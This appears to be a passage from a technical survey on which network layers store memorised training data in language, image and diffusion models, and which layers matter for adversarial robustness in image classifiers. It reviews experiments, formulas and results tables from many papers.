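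If a model identifies the true class before it gives a memorised wrong label, the correct answer should still be present in its middle layers. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested this on reasoning tasks in *Reason to Rote*. They trained a four-layer transformer from scratch to add four-digit numbers, and an eight-layer one to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" In each task, 5% of the training answers were wrong. Both models memorised these and still answered nearly all new questions correctly.

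The addition model first learned to give the correct sums even for the mislabelled problems, and only later switched to the memorised wrong answers. To see what each layer contributed after training, Du and colleagues applied the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers, a method called the logit lens, and looked at the first digit of the answer. At the third of the four layers, this digit was correct for about half of the mislabelled problems and matched the memorised answer for about a tenth. At the last layer, it matched the memorised answer almost every time.

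The model also relied on the correct calculation when it recalled memorised answers. To answer the question about Adam correctly, the model has to work out that his mentor is Drew before it can name Drew's crush. When Du and colleagues removed the information about this middle person from the activations, the model became less likely to give its memorised wrong answers, even though recalling them does not require identifying that person. Its accuracy on new questions fell more.

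In the addition model, the change was traced to individual neurons. For the memorised error 3536 + 4028 = 6108, the most important neuron responded strongly to this problem before memorisation, with an activation of 2.07. Afterwards its activation was 0.18, while its response to most other sums changed little. When the activations that the feedforward part of a layer had produced before memorisation were restored, the model lost much of its ability to give the memorised answers but still solved new problems about as well. The early layers had less influence than the late ones.

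Like the image classifiers, this model therefore does the general computation first and applies the memorised correction later. It also fits the pattern Dankers and Titov found, since it generalised almost perfectly. Both models were tiny and had not been pretrained on other text, so larger language models may behave differently.

### Evidence for early and late layers in recitation

Reciting a passage requires a model to get dozens of tokens right in a row, whereas a wrong label is only a single exception to a rule. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-Neo-125M the first 50 tokens of each of 13,450 passages from its training data. They counted a passage as memorised if the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly, which it did for 442 passages. They compared these with 12,422 passages for which the model got at most the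 first ten of the next 50 tokens right.

Gradients were more concentrated in early layers for memorised passages and in late layers for other passages. One attention head in the second layer stood out. Each layer has several such heads, and each head selects the earlier tokens to take information from. This one attended mostly to the rarest tokens in the prompt, with a correlation of −0.97 between attention and how common a token was. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a passage's rare words as a signature for looking up the rest. In one passage, replacing the word "email" with a random token cut the correct continuation from 50 tokens to about five, although the word came some 20 tokens before the end of the prompt.

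Stoehr and colleagues then fine-tuned only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, to make memorised passages less likely while preserving the model's other output. The average correct continuation fell from 50 tokens to about 27, as it did when they fine-tuned all the weights. Fine-tuning a random 0.1% had almost no effect. A small set of weights is therefore enough to disrupt recitation. Because they chose the weights from all layers, this experiment does not test whether early layers hold the passages. Their evidence for early layers comes mainly from gradients, which did poorly in Dankers and Titov's control test, though that test concerned wrong labels.

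Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, came to the opposite conclusion. They studied six larger GPT-Neo and Pythia models, with 1.3 to 12 billion weights. In one layer at a time, they replaced the attention calculation

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

with I · V. The softmax term is a table of how much each token takes from every token before it, and V holds the information to be taken. The identity matrix I makes each token take information only from itself. The layer's feedforward part continues to work as usual.

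Bypassing attention in layers from the last quarter of GPT-Neo 1.3B sharply reduced exact recitation, with almost no loss on standard tests of language and reasoning. Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in late layers is mainly responsible for memorisation, while early layers support general abilities. The effect was weaker in larger models. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing redundant attention heads from Pythia models and GPT-2-XL also suppresses recitation.

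However, bypassing attention in early layers also stopped recitation almost completely, though it reduced accuracy on the standard tests to chance and made the model produce gibberish. The experiment therefore shows where one can reduce recitation with little loss of performance, which may not be where the model stores the text.

Menta and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the collapse. Suppose that bypassing attention in layer L changes the last token's activation by D_L. After the next layer, the size of the change is at most

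(1 + ‖W_{L+1}‖)(1 + α_{L+1}) ‖D_L‖

where W_{L+1} is a linear approximation of that layer's feedforward part and α_{L+1} is the share of attention that the last token gives to itself. Neither factor is below 1, so the bound can only grow as the change passes through further layers, and early changes pass through the most. The formula limits how large the change can become but does not prove that it actually grows.

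### Is there a specific location at all?

Both studies compare memorised passages with passages that may differ in other ways, such as how predictable they are. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by causing the memorisation themselves. They continued training a Pythia model from a saved checkpoint in two runs on almost the same data. One run's data also contained repeated copies of passages from web pages published after the original training data was collected, and the other run served as a control.

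They then gave both versions of the 160-million-weight model the same prompt and copied activations from the memorising version into the control. The control predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens without any copying. For the others, copying one layer's activations could make the control produce the next one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four.

Huang and colleagues also asked whether the memorising version needed its own weights in each layer. For the feedforward part of a layer, they calculated

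R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

Each p is the share of cases in which the control produced the memorised token. For p_in, the control received the memorising model's input to the feedforward part and processed it with its own weights. For p_out, it received the memorising model's feedforward output instead, and for p_none it received neither. If R is close to 1, the control's weights process the input just as well as the memorising model's, even though they never learned the passage. If R is close to 0, this step requires the memorising model's weights. The same calculation works for attention.

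R was above 0.5 in most layers, so these layers mainly relied on abilities that the control also had. Huang and colleagues conclude that recitation is intertwined with general language ability and has no separate mechanism. However, R was lowest, at about 0.3, in early parts of the 12-layer model: the feedforward parts of the second and fourth layers and the attention parts of the second and fifth. Huang and colleagues say that these parts probably store memorised information. The attention head that Stoehr and colleagues identified in GPT-Neo is also in the second layer.

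Recitation can also stop without the information being gone. Huang and colleagues applied three methods for removing memorised passages to GPT-Neo-125M, including the fine-tuning of 0.1% of weights by Stoehr and colleagues. They then tried around 1,000 variations of each prompt and recorded the longest stretch of the 50-token continuation that the model still recited:

| Removal method | Original prompt | Shorter or longer prompts | Prompts with words replaced |
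|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 tokens | 35 tokens | 31 tokens |
| Fine-tuning 0.1% of weights | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Removing neurons | 4 | 14 | 11 |

With the first two methods, the share of passages that the model reproduced in full rose from 22% to 56%. Trying many prompts gives more chances of success than trying one, so the averages make the removal look weaker than it was for a typical prompt. But the model is very unlikely to reproduce all 50 tokens by chance, so in these cases it must still have stored the text.

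### Following recitation through training

*Guess or Recall?* (2025) points out the gap between the evidence of Stoehr and Huang for early layers and that of Menta for late ones. In September 2026, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, approached the question by measuring which layers learn a passage during training. They used saved checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights. For a passage x and a training step s, they split the change in loss into contributions from different sources:

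ℓ(θ_{s+1}; x) − ℓ(θ_s; x) = − Σ_ρ ‖Φ_s(x)‖ · ‖u_s^ρ‖ · cos(Φ_s(x), u_s^ρ)

A source ρ can be a training sequence or weight decay, and u_s^ρ is the part of the weight update that comes from it. Φ_s(x) is the gradient of the loss on x, averaged over the step. The three factors measure how sensitive the loss on the passage x is to changes in the weights, how far the source moves the weights, and whether that movement helps or harms the model's prediction of x, with a positive cosine meaning it helps. Each contribution is a sum over weights, so one can also split it by layer.

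Eichin and colleagues studied 128 passages per model, half of them memorised. They split the memorised passages into frequent ones, with more than five copies in the training data, and rare ones. They then added each passage to a simulated training step and measured how closely the resulting update matched the change the passage required. In Pythia-1B, the cosine similarity was 0.3 to 0.4 for frequent memorised passages, about 0.25 for rare ones and about 0.18 for unmemorised ones. This alignment and the sensitivity of memorised passages were both highest in early layers, and the alignment was strongest in the feedforward parts.

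In the first four layers of Pythia-1B, updates from other training data also tended to undo what the model had learned about the frequent passages, which may explain why it needed repeated copies to retain them. This interference affected the rare passages much less.

To test whether these weights mattered in the finished model, Eichin and colleagues set the most influential ones to zero, except those in the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers. In Pythia-1B, removing about one weight in 50,000 stopped the model from reciting the memorised passages and only slightly increased its loss on other text. Most of these weights were in attention parts, and most were in early layers.

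In models with up to 1 billion weights, disabling a single attention head in the first layer removed all but 6 of the 64 memorised passages, although it also raised the loss on other text by about 0.25. From 1.4 billion weights upwards, none of the heads tested had this effect, and the attention layers that memorised passages shared most strongly were later in the network.

This partly reconciles the earlier results. Menta and colleagues bypassed all the attention in a layer, and doing this in an early layer destroys general abilities along with recitation. Eichin and colleagues disabled far fewer weights and mostly separated the two. Early layers can therefore contain weights that matter much more for recitation than for other text, which a test on whole layers cannot detect. Menta and colleagues also did not bypass the feedforward parts, where the signs of learning were strongest.

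Model size probably explains another part of the disagreement. Stoehr and colleagues used a model with 125 million weights, and Huang and colleagues swapped activations in one with 160 million. The smallest model Menta and colleagues used had 1.3 billion, close to the size at which disabling one early head stopped working in Pythia. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Eichin and colleagues found that early layers were the most involved in learning and forgetting across the Pythia family.

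A model may need its late layers to recite memorised text even if those layers don't store it, because they turn information from earlier layers into a choice of token. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) supports this with the logit lens. The probability of the next token rose slowly through the early layers and jumped in the late ones, for memorised and other text alike, so the jump seems to be a general step in producing output. Adding noise disrupted the activations of early layers most. The paper hypothesises that early layers prepare the recitation and late layers convert it into output.

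Where memorised text appears to be held may also depend on whether one tests how a recitation starts or how it continues. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) searched for circuits, the smallest sets of connected components that perform a particular function. The circuits that started a recitation could also continue it, but some circuits could only continue one. Counting only complete recitations therefore does not show whether an experiment has disrupted the start or the continuation.

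Huang and colleagues' objection still applies, because Eichin and colleagues tested their edited models only with the original prompts, and other prompts might still recover the text. Eichin and colleagues also had to leave out one part of the training update and estimate another, because the Pythia checkpoints lack the necessary records. Their results are good evidence that early layers play a large part in learning to recite, but they do not show that the text is stored only there.

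### Copied images

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion can reproduce training images when given the right prompt. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. Its cross-attention layers let the words of the prompt influence the image. At each step, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and uses the difference to steer the image towards the prompt.

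Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, compared how each cross-attention head behaves in the two cases:

S = 1 − cos(A_c, A_u)

A_c and A_u are the head's attention patterns with and without the prompt, so a high score means the prompt strongly changes what the head attends to. For memorised images, a few heads in the first four of the 16 cross-attention layers had unusually high scores. In later layers, memorised and other images gave similar scores. Weakening the three highest-scoring heads in an early layer reduced copying substantially, while weakening the three lowest-scoring made almost no difference.

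Their full method leaves the heads in place and removes only part of their output. If H_c and H_u are a head's outputs with and without the prompt, and R = H_c − H_u, the new output is

H_c − λ (⟨H_c, R⟩ / ‖R‖²) R

With λ = 1, this removes everything in H_c that points along R, the direction in which the prompt changed the output. Lian and colleagues applied it to the three highest-scoring heads per layer in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the four highest in version 2.0. They used 500 and 219 prompts that were known to reproduce training images, and generated eight images for each. The copying score below measures similarity to the nearest training image, and the prompt score measures how well the image matches the prompt:

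| Layers changed | Copying, v1.4 | Prompt match, v1.4 | Copying, v2.0 | Prompt match, v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 5 to 8 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 9 to 12 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 13 to 16 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| 5 to 16 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| All | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Changing the first four layers lowered the copying score by 69% in version 1.4 and 58% in version 2.0, though the images matched their prompts somewhat less well. No other group of four layers lowered the score nearly as much. Changing all twelve later layers lowered it by 58% and 41%, but weakened the match to the prompts much more. Later layers therefore also contribute to copying, at least in combination.

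The comparison may favour early layers, because Lian and colleagues chose the heads using a score that separates memorised images from others only in those layers. If different heads matter for copying in later layers, this score could miss them.

The experiment also changed only cross-attention. Weakening it in early layers may stop the network from responding to the prompt that triggers a copy, while the image remains stored in other weights. Layer position is also harder to interpret in a diffusion model. Lian and colleagues ran the network for 50 steps per image, using the result of each step as the input to the next, so what the last layers produce at one step affects the first layers at the next.

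## Where in the network adversarial perturbations take effect

An adversarial attack changes an image's pixels so slightly that people can barely see it, but the change grows inside the network until it is large enough to produce the wrong class. To find the layers responsible, some researchers have trained only part of a network to resist attacks, and they conclude that early layers matter most. Others have fitted probes to the activations of attacked images and conclude that attacks fool only the last layers.

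### How a small change grows

To follow a perturbation through a network, Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022), in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, define the perturbation-to-signal ratio at layer l:

PSR_l = ‖f_l(x) − f_l(x + e)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

Here f_l(x) is the output of layer l for the image x, and e is the perturbation. Dividing by the size of the original activation makes layers with different numbers of outputs comparable.

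For example, suppose an attack changes every value in an image by the full budget of 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a typical value is 0.5, the ratio of the change to the value is about 0.06 at the input. If each layer then increases this ratio 1.3-fold (an invented rate), it reaches 0.06 × 1.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.83 after ten layers, where the change is nearly as large as the activation.

The ratio grows at a layer only if the layer amplifies the perturbation more than it amplifies the image. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the growth is

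PSR_l / PSR_{l−1} = (‖W d‖ / ‖d‖) / (‖W h‖ / ‖h‖)

where h is the incoming activation and d is the change in it. Random noise spreads over all directions, including many that W hardly amplifies. A gradient-based attack looks for the pixel changes that the layers together amplify in the most harmful way.

Bakiskan and colleagues measured the ratio after every convolution in networks trained on CIFAR-10. The perturbation grew strongly in normally trained networks, but adversarial training limited this growth. The gap between the two kinds of network widened fastest in the early layers.

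Repeated multiplication alone would not make early layers more important than later ones. In the example above, keeping the ratio constant across any one layer, whether the first or the tenth, would lower the final value from 0.83 to 0.64. The ratio also ignores direction, so a large change may be harmless if later layers do not respond to it. Finding out which layers have to be robust requires changing how the layers learn.

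### Retraining part of a network

In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) divided each of two ResNets and two VGG networks into six modules, at the points where the image resolution falls. They first trained each network in full, either normally or adversarially. They then reset all the modules on one side of a cut-off point and retrained them with the other method, keeping the rest frozen. They repeated this for each cut-off point and measured robust accuracy against a 200-step PGD attack.

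On CIFAR-10, the networks were robust only if their early modules were last trained on adversarial examples. Retraining only the late modules on adversarial examples did not make a normally trained network robust. Retraining just the first two modules on clean examples removed an adversarially trained network's robustness but hardly changed its clean accuracy.

Siddiqui and Breuel also moved the cut-off one layer at a time through ResNet-18. The first layer gave the largest gain in robustness, and the gains levelled off after about seven layers. They also tried every combination of modules, in case an early and a late module worked well together. Median robust accuracy fell whenever the early modules had not been adversarially trained.

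Later modules mattered more for larger images. This effect already appeared on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that objects in larger images cover more pixels, so the network has to combine information from a wider area. On the full ImageNet, the third to fifth modules of a ResNet-50 also contributed substantially to robustness, which was still poor without the first two.

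However, the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 results are not directly comparable. The ImageNet experiments used a single-step form of adversarial training, which takes less compute, with half the maximum perturbation (4/255), and retrained on attacked images only. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, half of the images in each batch were unaltered. The greater importance of middle layers may therefore be due partly to the training method.

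Siddiqui and Breuel also compared the activations of clean and attacked images using t-SNE, a method that plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions, generally placing similar items close together. In a normally trained ResNet-50, the two sets of activations already differed after the first block and barely overlapped after the fourth. In an adversarially trained one, they nearly coincided. They conclude that attacks on a normal network create features that ordinary images never produce, rather than imitating the features of another class. Because t-SNE distorts distances, the plots are better evidence that a difference exists than of its size.

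### Resetting early layers

Like Zhang, Bengio and Singer, Siddiqui and Breuel reset single layers without retraining them, but they also tested their network, a ResNet-50, on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, resetting an early layer tended to make the network considerably more robust, and no reset made it much less robust. They saw a similar tendency on ImageNet, but resets did so much general damage there that the results are harder to interpret. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that training itself creates the vulnerability.

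A gain in robust accuracy after a reset means little unless the network still classifies clean images well. A normally trained network has almost no robust accuracy, so a reset can hardly lower it. A broken network that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label would score 10% under any attack.

*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for natural corruptions such as blur and noise. Freezing the early layers of a ResNet-50 early in training raised its accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images from 39.2% to 42.5%. Resetting those layers to an earlier state partway through training, then changing them only slightly, raised it to 43.1%. Yang and colleagues argue that early layers first acquire robust features and then lose them.

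In one of their own tests, they froze the early layers of ResNet-18 at different points from epoch 0 to epoch 40, and robustness fell slightly the later they froze them. Layers frozen at epoch 0 have random weights and have learned nothing, so it seems more likely that long training makes these layers fragile than that a short period of training makes them robust. The parallel with adversarial attacks is loose, since nobody chooses a natural corruption to exploit a particular network.

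### Adversarial training for some layers only

Bakiskan and colleagues ran a finer version of the retraining experiment on CIFAR-10, moving the cut-off one layer at a time through a ResNet with 11.2 million weights and a VGG network with 14.7 million. They label each experiment with a four-character code, in which the first two characters describe the early layers and the last two describe the late layers. "A" stands for adversarial training and "N" for natural (normal) training. "1" means the layers kept their weights from the first round of training, in which the whole network learned together, and "2" means the researchers reset the layers and retrained them in a second round.

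In A1N2, for example, the whole network is first trained adversarially. The early layers are then frozen, while the late layers are reset to random weights and trained normally. Resetting and retraining can change accuracy by itself, so the experiments also include controls such as A1A2, in which both rounds of training are adversarial.

These are the ResNet's robust accuracies, in per cent, against 100 steps of PGD for three of the cut-off points. The early part always includes the first convolution.

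| Code | Early layers | Late layers | Cut after stage 1 | Cut after stage 2 | Cut after stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1N2 | adversarial, frozen | reset, normal | 1.4 | 12.5 | 29.3 |
| N1A2 | normal, frozen | reset, adversarial | 43.1 | 17.5 | failed to train |
| A2N1 | reset, adversarial | normal, frozen | 13.6 | 29.8 | 45.8 |
| N2A1 | reset, normal | adversarial, frozen | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

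With adversarial training throughout, the network reached 48.4%, and with normal training throughout, 0%.

Several of these results suggest that early layers are important for robustness. Normal retraining of the early part (N2A1) destroyed robustness even when only the first convolution and stage 1 had changed. Adversarial retraining of everything up to stage 3 (A2N1) gave almost full robustness, although the last stage, which holds most of the weights, had been trained only on clean images. When the first three stages were normally trained and frozen (N1A2), adversarial training of the rest left accuracy at chance level. The same happened in the VGG network at an even earlier cut-off.

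The table does not support Siddiqui and Breuel's stronger conclusion that retraining only the early layers is both necessary and sufficient. Adversarial training of the later layers almost completely compensated for a normally trained first stage, with robust accuracy reaching 43.1%. When the first two stages were robust but the later layers were trained normally, robust accuracy was only 12.5%. Later layers can apparently still learn fragile patterns from the output of robust early layers if nothing in their training discourages it.

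Bakiskan and colleagues base their main conclusion on the loss under attack, because robust accuracy stays at zero until the network is nearly right. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.49 and another gives it 0.01. Both are wrong, but the first has a loss of −ln 0.49 = 0.71 and the second a loss of −ln 0.01 = 4.61. In the A1N2 experiments, keeping the first four convolutions from adversarial training lowered the loss from 38 to 27, while robust accuracy rose only to 0.2%.

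The loss was 19.8 when the adversarially trained part ended at stage 1, 10.7 when it ended at stage 2 and 6.8 when it ended at stage 3. In both networks, the loss fell nearly exponentially as the number of adversarially trained layers increased, so the first few layers accounted for most of the reduction. Bakiskan and colleagues conclude that all layers contribute to robustness but early ones contribute more. When they retrained the early layers instead, the ResNet again followed an exponential curve, but the VGG network followed a wavy one that they could not explain.

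Accuracy ranks the stages differently from loss in the same experiments. Stage 1 halved the loss but raised robust accuracy by only 1.4 points, while stages 3 and 4 reduced the loss much less but added about 16 points each. An image counts as correct only once most of the attack's effect has gone, so accuracy favours whichever layers come last in the sequence. Loss can also mislead, because it falls when a network becomes less confident in its wrong answers, even if it gets no more images right.

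**One layer at a time.** A third experiment largely avoids this problem, because changing only one layer kept robust accuracy well above zero. Bakiskan and colleagues took the adversarially trained ResNet, reset a single layer and retrained it normally:

| Layer retrained normally | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| First convolution | 14.1% |
| First convolution of stage 2 | 15.8% |
| First convolution of stage 3 | 24.8% |
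| First convolution of stage 4 | 32.6% |
| Final classifier | 45.1% |

A single fragile layer near the input can undo most of a network's robustness. The first convolution holds less than 0.1% of the weights, so the number of weights cannot explain its influence. Conversely, adversarially training only one layer of a normal network never raised its robust accuracy to even 10%.

Each experiment ran only once, so small differences between neighbouring layers may be due to chance. The overall trend is much larger than these differences.

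### Attacks that change only the last layers

*Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, a 2024 workshop paper, seems to suggest the opposite. In ResNet-152 networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, attacks changed the final classification, but the activations in early and intermediate layers still largely corresponded to the true class.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, describe a similar experiment in more detail. They fitted a linear probe to each layer of a ResNet-152 and then attacked the network's final output within the usual budget. The attack hardly lowered the probes' accuracy, except at the very last layers. The probability they gave to the attacker's chosen class also rose only there. If the attack made the network classify a dog as a car, probes in the middle of the network still mostly predicted "dog".

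They next attacked the probes themselves, one layer at a time. Each attack reduced its target probe's accuracy to zero but affected distant layers much less. Attacks on early layers did not fool middle or late ones, and attacks on middle layers did not fool early or late ones.

Intermediate layers are therefore not hard to fool. A standard attack computes its gradient from the final output alone, so it can succeed without changing what a probe elsewhere in the network would predict. In *LAFEAT* (2021), Yu, Gao and Xu reported that the hidden features of some supposedly robust models were surprisingly easy to attack, and used them to build a stronger attack on the whole network.

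### Whether the two claims conflict

The retraining experiments test which layers must learn to be robust, while the probes show where the decision changes under one particular attack. The earlier invented example shows how both findings can be true. After five layers, the perturbation-to-signal ratio is only 0.22, so a probe there could easily still give the right class. After ten layers it is 0.83, and the decision may have flipped. The early layers still contribute as much to the ratio's growth as the late ones.

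Siddiqui and Breuel's t-SNE plots are also compatible with the probe results, because an attacked image of a dog can have activations unlike those of any ordinary image and still be on the "dog" side of a probe's boundary.

The claims conflict if "faithful to the true class" means that normally trained intermediate layers are robust. The N1A2 experiments of Bakiskan and colleagues come close to testing whether they are. If the first three stages of a normal network preserved the true class under every attack within the budget, new late layers should be able to learn to recover it from those stages' output, but the training collapsed.

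The probe experiment attacked a fixed output and then probed the middle layers. Adversarial training instead computes new attacks against the late layers as they learn, so the perturbations target whichever intermediate features those layers rely on. Bakiskan and colleagues believe that the perturbation had grown too large by the time it reached the late layers for them to learn anything. Unsuitable training settings can also cause a collapse, but the network with only two normal stages did train, and it reached just 17.5%.

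### Defences that read intermediate layers

If an attack on the output leaves intermediate layers unaffected, combining predictions from many layers might provide a defence. Fort and Lakshminarayanan built one on this idea. Their network receives each image at four resolutions at once, with random noise, shifts and colour changes, and linear classifiers at many layers each give every class a score. A rule called CrossMax combines the scores:

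1. For each layer, subtract its highest score from all its scores, so that no layer can dominate.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it, so that no class can win on the strength of one layer.
3. Give each class its third-highest remaining score across the layers, and choose the class with the highest result.

An attacker would have to fool several layers at once to change the answer. Against AutoAttack, a standard suite of automated attacks, the best version without adversarial training had a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Only part of this robustness came from the intermediate layers. On CIFAR-10, the multi-resolution input alone gave 41%, combining the layers raised this to 53%, and combining three such networks raised it to about 72%.

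Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, showed that most of this robustness was not real. The defence suffered from gradient masking, meaning its gradients do not lead an attacker to existing adversarial examples. The random changes to the image made the loss extremely uneven, and CrossMax also hid useful gradients. As a check, they altered the network's last layer to guarantee that every image had an adversarial example nearby, but the attack from the original evaluation found one in only 60% of cases.

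They then trained the defence with its published code and strengthened the attack step by step, using 100 test images per dataset:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + attack a copy that averages the layers' scores, then apply the result to the real network | 32.6% | 22.2% |
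| + average the gradients over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The third row from the bottom is the most relevant to the layers. Without CrossMax, the attack could follow gradients from all the layers together, and it found perturbations that fooled enough of them at once to defeat the real defence. Attacks on one layer may not spread to the others, but an attacker can still target many layers within the same budget.

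The first version of this evaluation reported almost no robustness because of an error. Fort (2025) found in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that each round of the attack started from the previous round's output and received a new perturbation budget of 8/255. After 20 rounds, a pixel value could have changed by up to 160/255. The figures in the table come from the corrected version.

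Fort also reports a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that used all 54 layers, still far below the 48% in the original paper. He questions whether every successful attack should count as a failure. At a lecture, he showed the audience an attacked picture of a house and a short list of classes, and most people chose "road", as the network had. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues found recognisable changes like this in some of their adversarial examples but not in others.

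*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) revives the idea for normally trained networks. A ResNet-18 that classified images by their features in several middle layers was 46.1% accurate under attack, compared with 4.9% using its ordinary output and 50.7% with adversarial training. Such accuracies can fall sharply when an attack also targets the middle layers, as they did for CrossMax.

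### Vision transformers and repairs to single layers

Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, attacked 500 ImageNet images so that a 12-layer vision transformer would represent each one like an image of another class. They compared the clean and attacked activations at every layer, using the token the model uses for classification. The activations were very similar in layers 0 to 2, drifted apart in layers 3 to 8 and diverged sharply in layers 9 to 11, where the attacked image also came to resemble its target. The attack optimised the final representation directly, so a large change in the last layers was to be expected.

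They also looked for neurons that were among the most influential for the attacked image but not for the clean one, measuring influence by activation times gradient. These neurons were rare in the early layers and much more common in later ones. The NeuroShield-ViT defence multiplies their activations by a small number, such as 0.1. It restored high accuracy on attacked images when applied to the first layer alone, but left accuracy near zero when applied only to the last layers, even though the differences were largest there.

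With the full defence, accuracy against 100-step PGD rose from 11.7% to 71.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.0% to 85.7%. These figures probably overstate the robustness, because Islam and colleagues report no attack that takes the defence into account. They also mention gradient masking as a possible reason why the defence hardly helped against a one-step attack. The comparison of layers is more useful, because it shows that blocking a given perturbation works best before it spreads.

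Results on other networks also suggest that it is better to intervene in early layers. *DeepProv* (2025) repairs a trained network by changing how selected neurons behave. Repairing one layer raised accuracy under attack by about 55 points on average, roughly 85% of the gain from repairing all layers. Repairs to early layers helped most. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) adds random noise to one layer's activations. The best layer was always one of the three convolutional layers, which come before the fully connected layers. Under a strong gradient-based attack, the first two convolutional layers worked best.

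The type of noise mattered as well as its position. With noise at the second layer and an attack budget of 0.10, accuracy was 54% when the noise was correlated between neurons and 26% when it was independent and equally strong in every neuron. Random noise can also mask gradients, as it did in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence, so such gains depend on whether the attack averages over the noise.

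In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), models fine-tuned on common perturbations such as blur were more likely than the original model to reach the correct answer at an earlier layer, and with greater confidence. The improvement did not carry over to other families of perturbation. Reaching the correct answer earlier may therefore show only that a model has learned to handle one family of perturbation.

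## How the number of layers affects adversarial robustness

Extra layers may make a network less robust, because a perturbation passes through every one of them, but they also give the network more weights with which to learn to resist attacks. Theorists have derived some results in which depth improves robustness and others in which depth reduces it. In experiments, the effect of depth depends on whether the network had adversarial training and on which stages received the extra layers.

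### How far a perturbation can grow

The simplest theoretical argument limits how much any change to the input can alter the output. Take a network in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix W_l and then applies ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The norm ‖W_l‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If two inputs reach layer l as activations h and h′, then

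‖W_l h − W_l h′‖ ≤ ‖W_l‖ · ‖h − h′‖

ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the inequality still holds after it. Applying it to each of the D layers in turn gives

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ (‖W_1‖ · ‖W_2‖ · … · ‖W_D‖) · ‖δ‖

A number L is a Lipschitz constant of the network if the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. The product of the layer norms is one such constant, and it depends strongly on depth. A perturbation can grow by a factor of up to 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, across 50 layers of norm 1.1, but must shrink to less than 8% of its original size if the norms are 0.95. Because of its shortcut, a ResNet block contributes a factor of 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of the block's own layers, so the bound for a ResNet never shrinks as blocks are added.

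The actual growth is usually far below the bound, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first number it receives and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a norm of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged. For ten such pairs, the bound is over a million, but the true factor is still 1.

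Whether an attack succeeds depends on how the change in the output compares with the margin, the lead of the highest class score over the next. Even an exact Lipschitz constant would not show this by itself. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten makes the constant ten times larger without changing any prediction. Likewise, the 50 layers of norm 0.95 shrink the difference between a cat and a dog as well as the perturbation.

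Some defences guarantee robustness by comparing a network's margin, the lead of its top class over the runner-up, with its Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. A perturbation δ can reduce the lead of one class over another by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖, so no perturbation shorter than margin / (√2 · L) can change the answer. The usual CIFAR-10 limit lets all 3,072 values change by 8/255, which allows a perturbation of length 1.74. With L = 1, a network would need a margin of at least 2.46 for the guarantee to cover every allowed perturbation. Keeping every layer's norm at 1 keeps L from exceeding 1 at any depth, but it also prevents each layer from increasing the distance between two images, so extra layers do not make a large margin easier to reach.

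### Results that depend on the starting weights

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, calculated the layer-product bound for networks with random weights. If layer j has h_j neurons and its weights have standard deviation σ_j, the expected Lipschitz constant is at most

(√h_0 + √h_1)σ_1 · (√h_1 + √h_2)σ_2 · … · (√h_{D−1} + √h_D)σ_D

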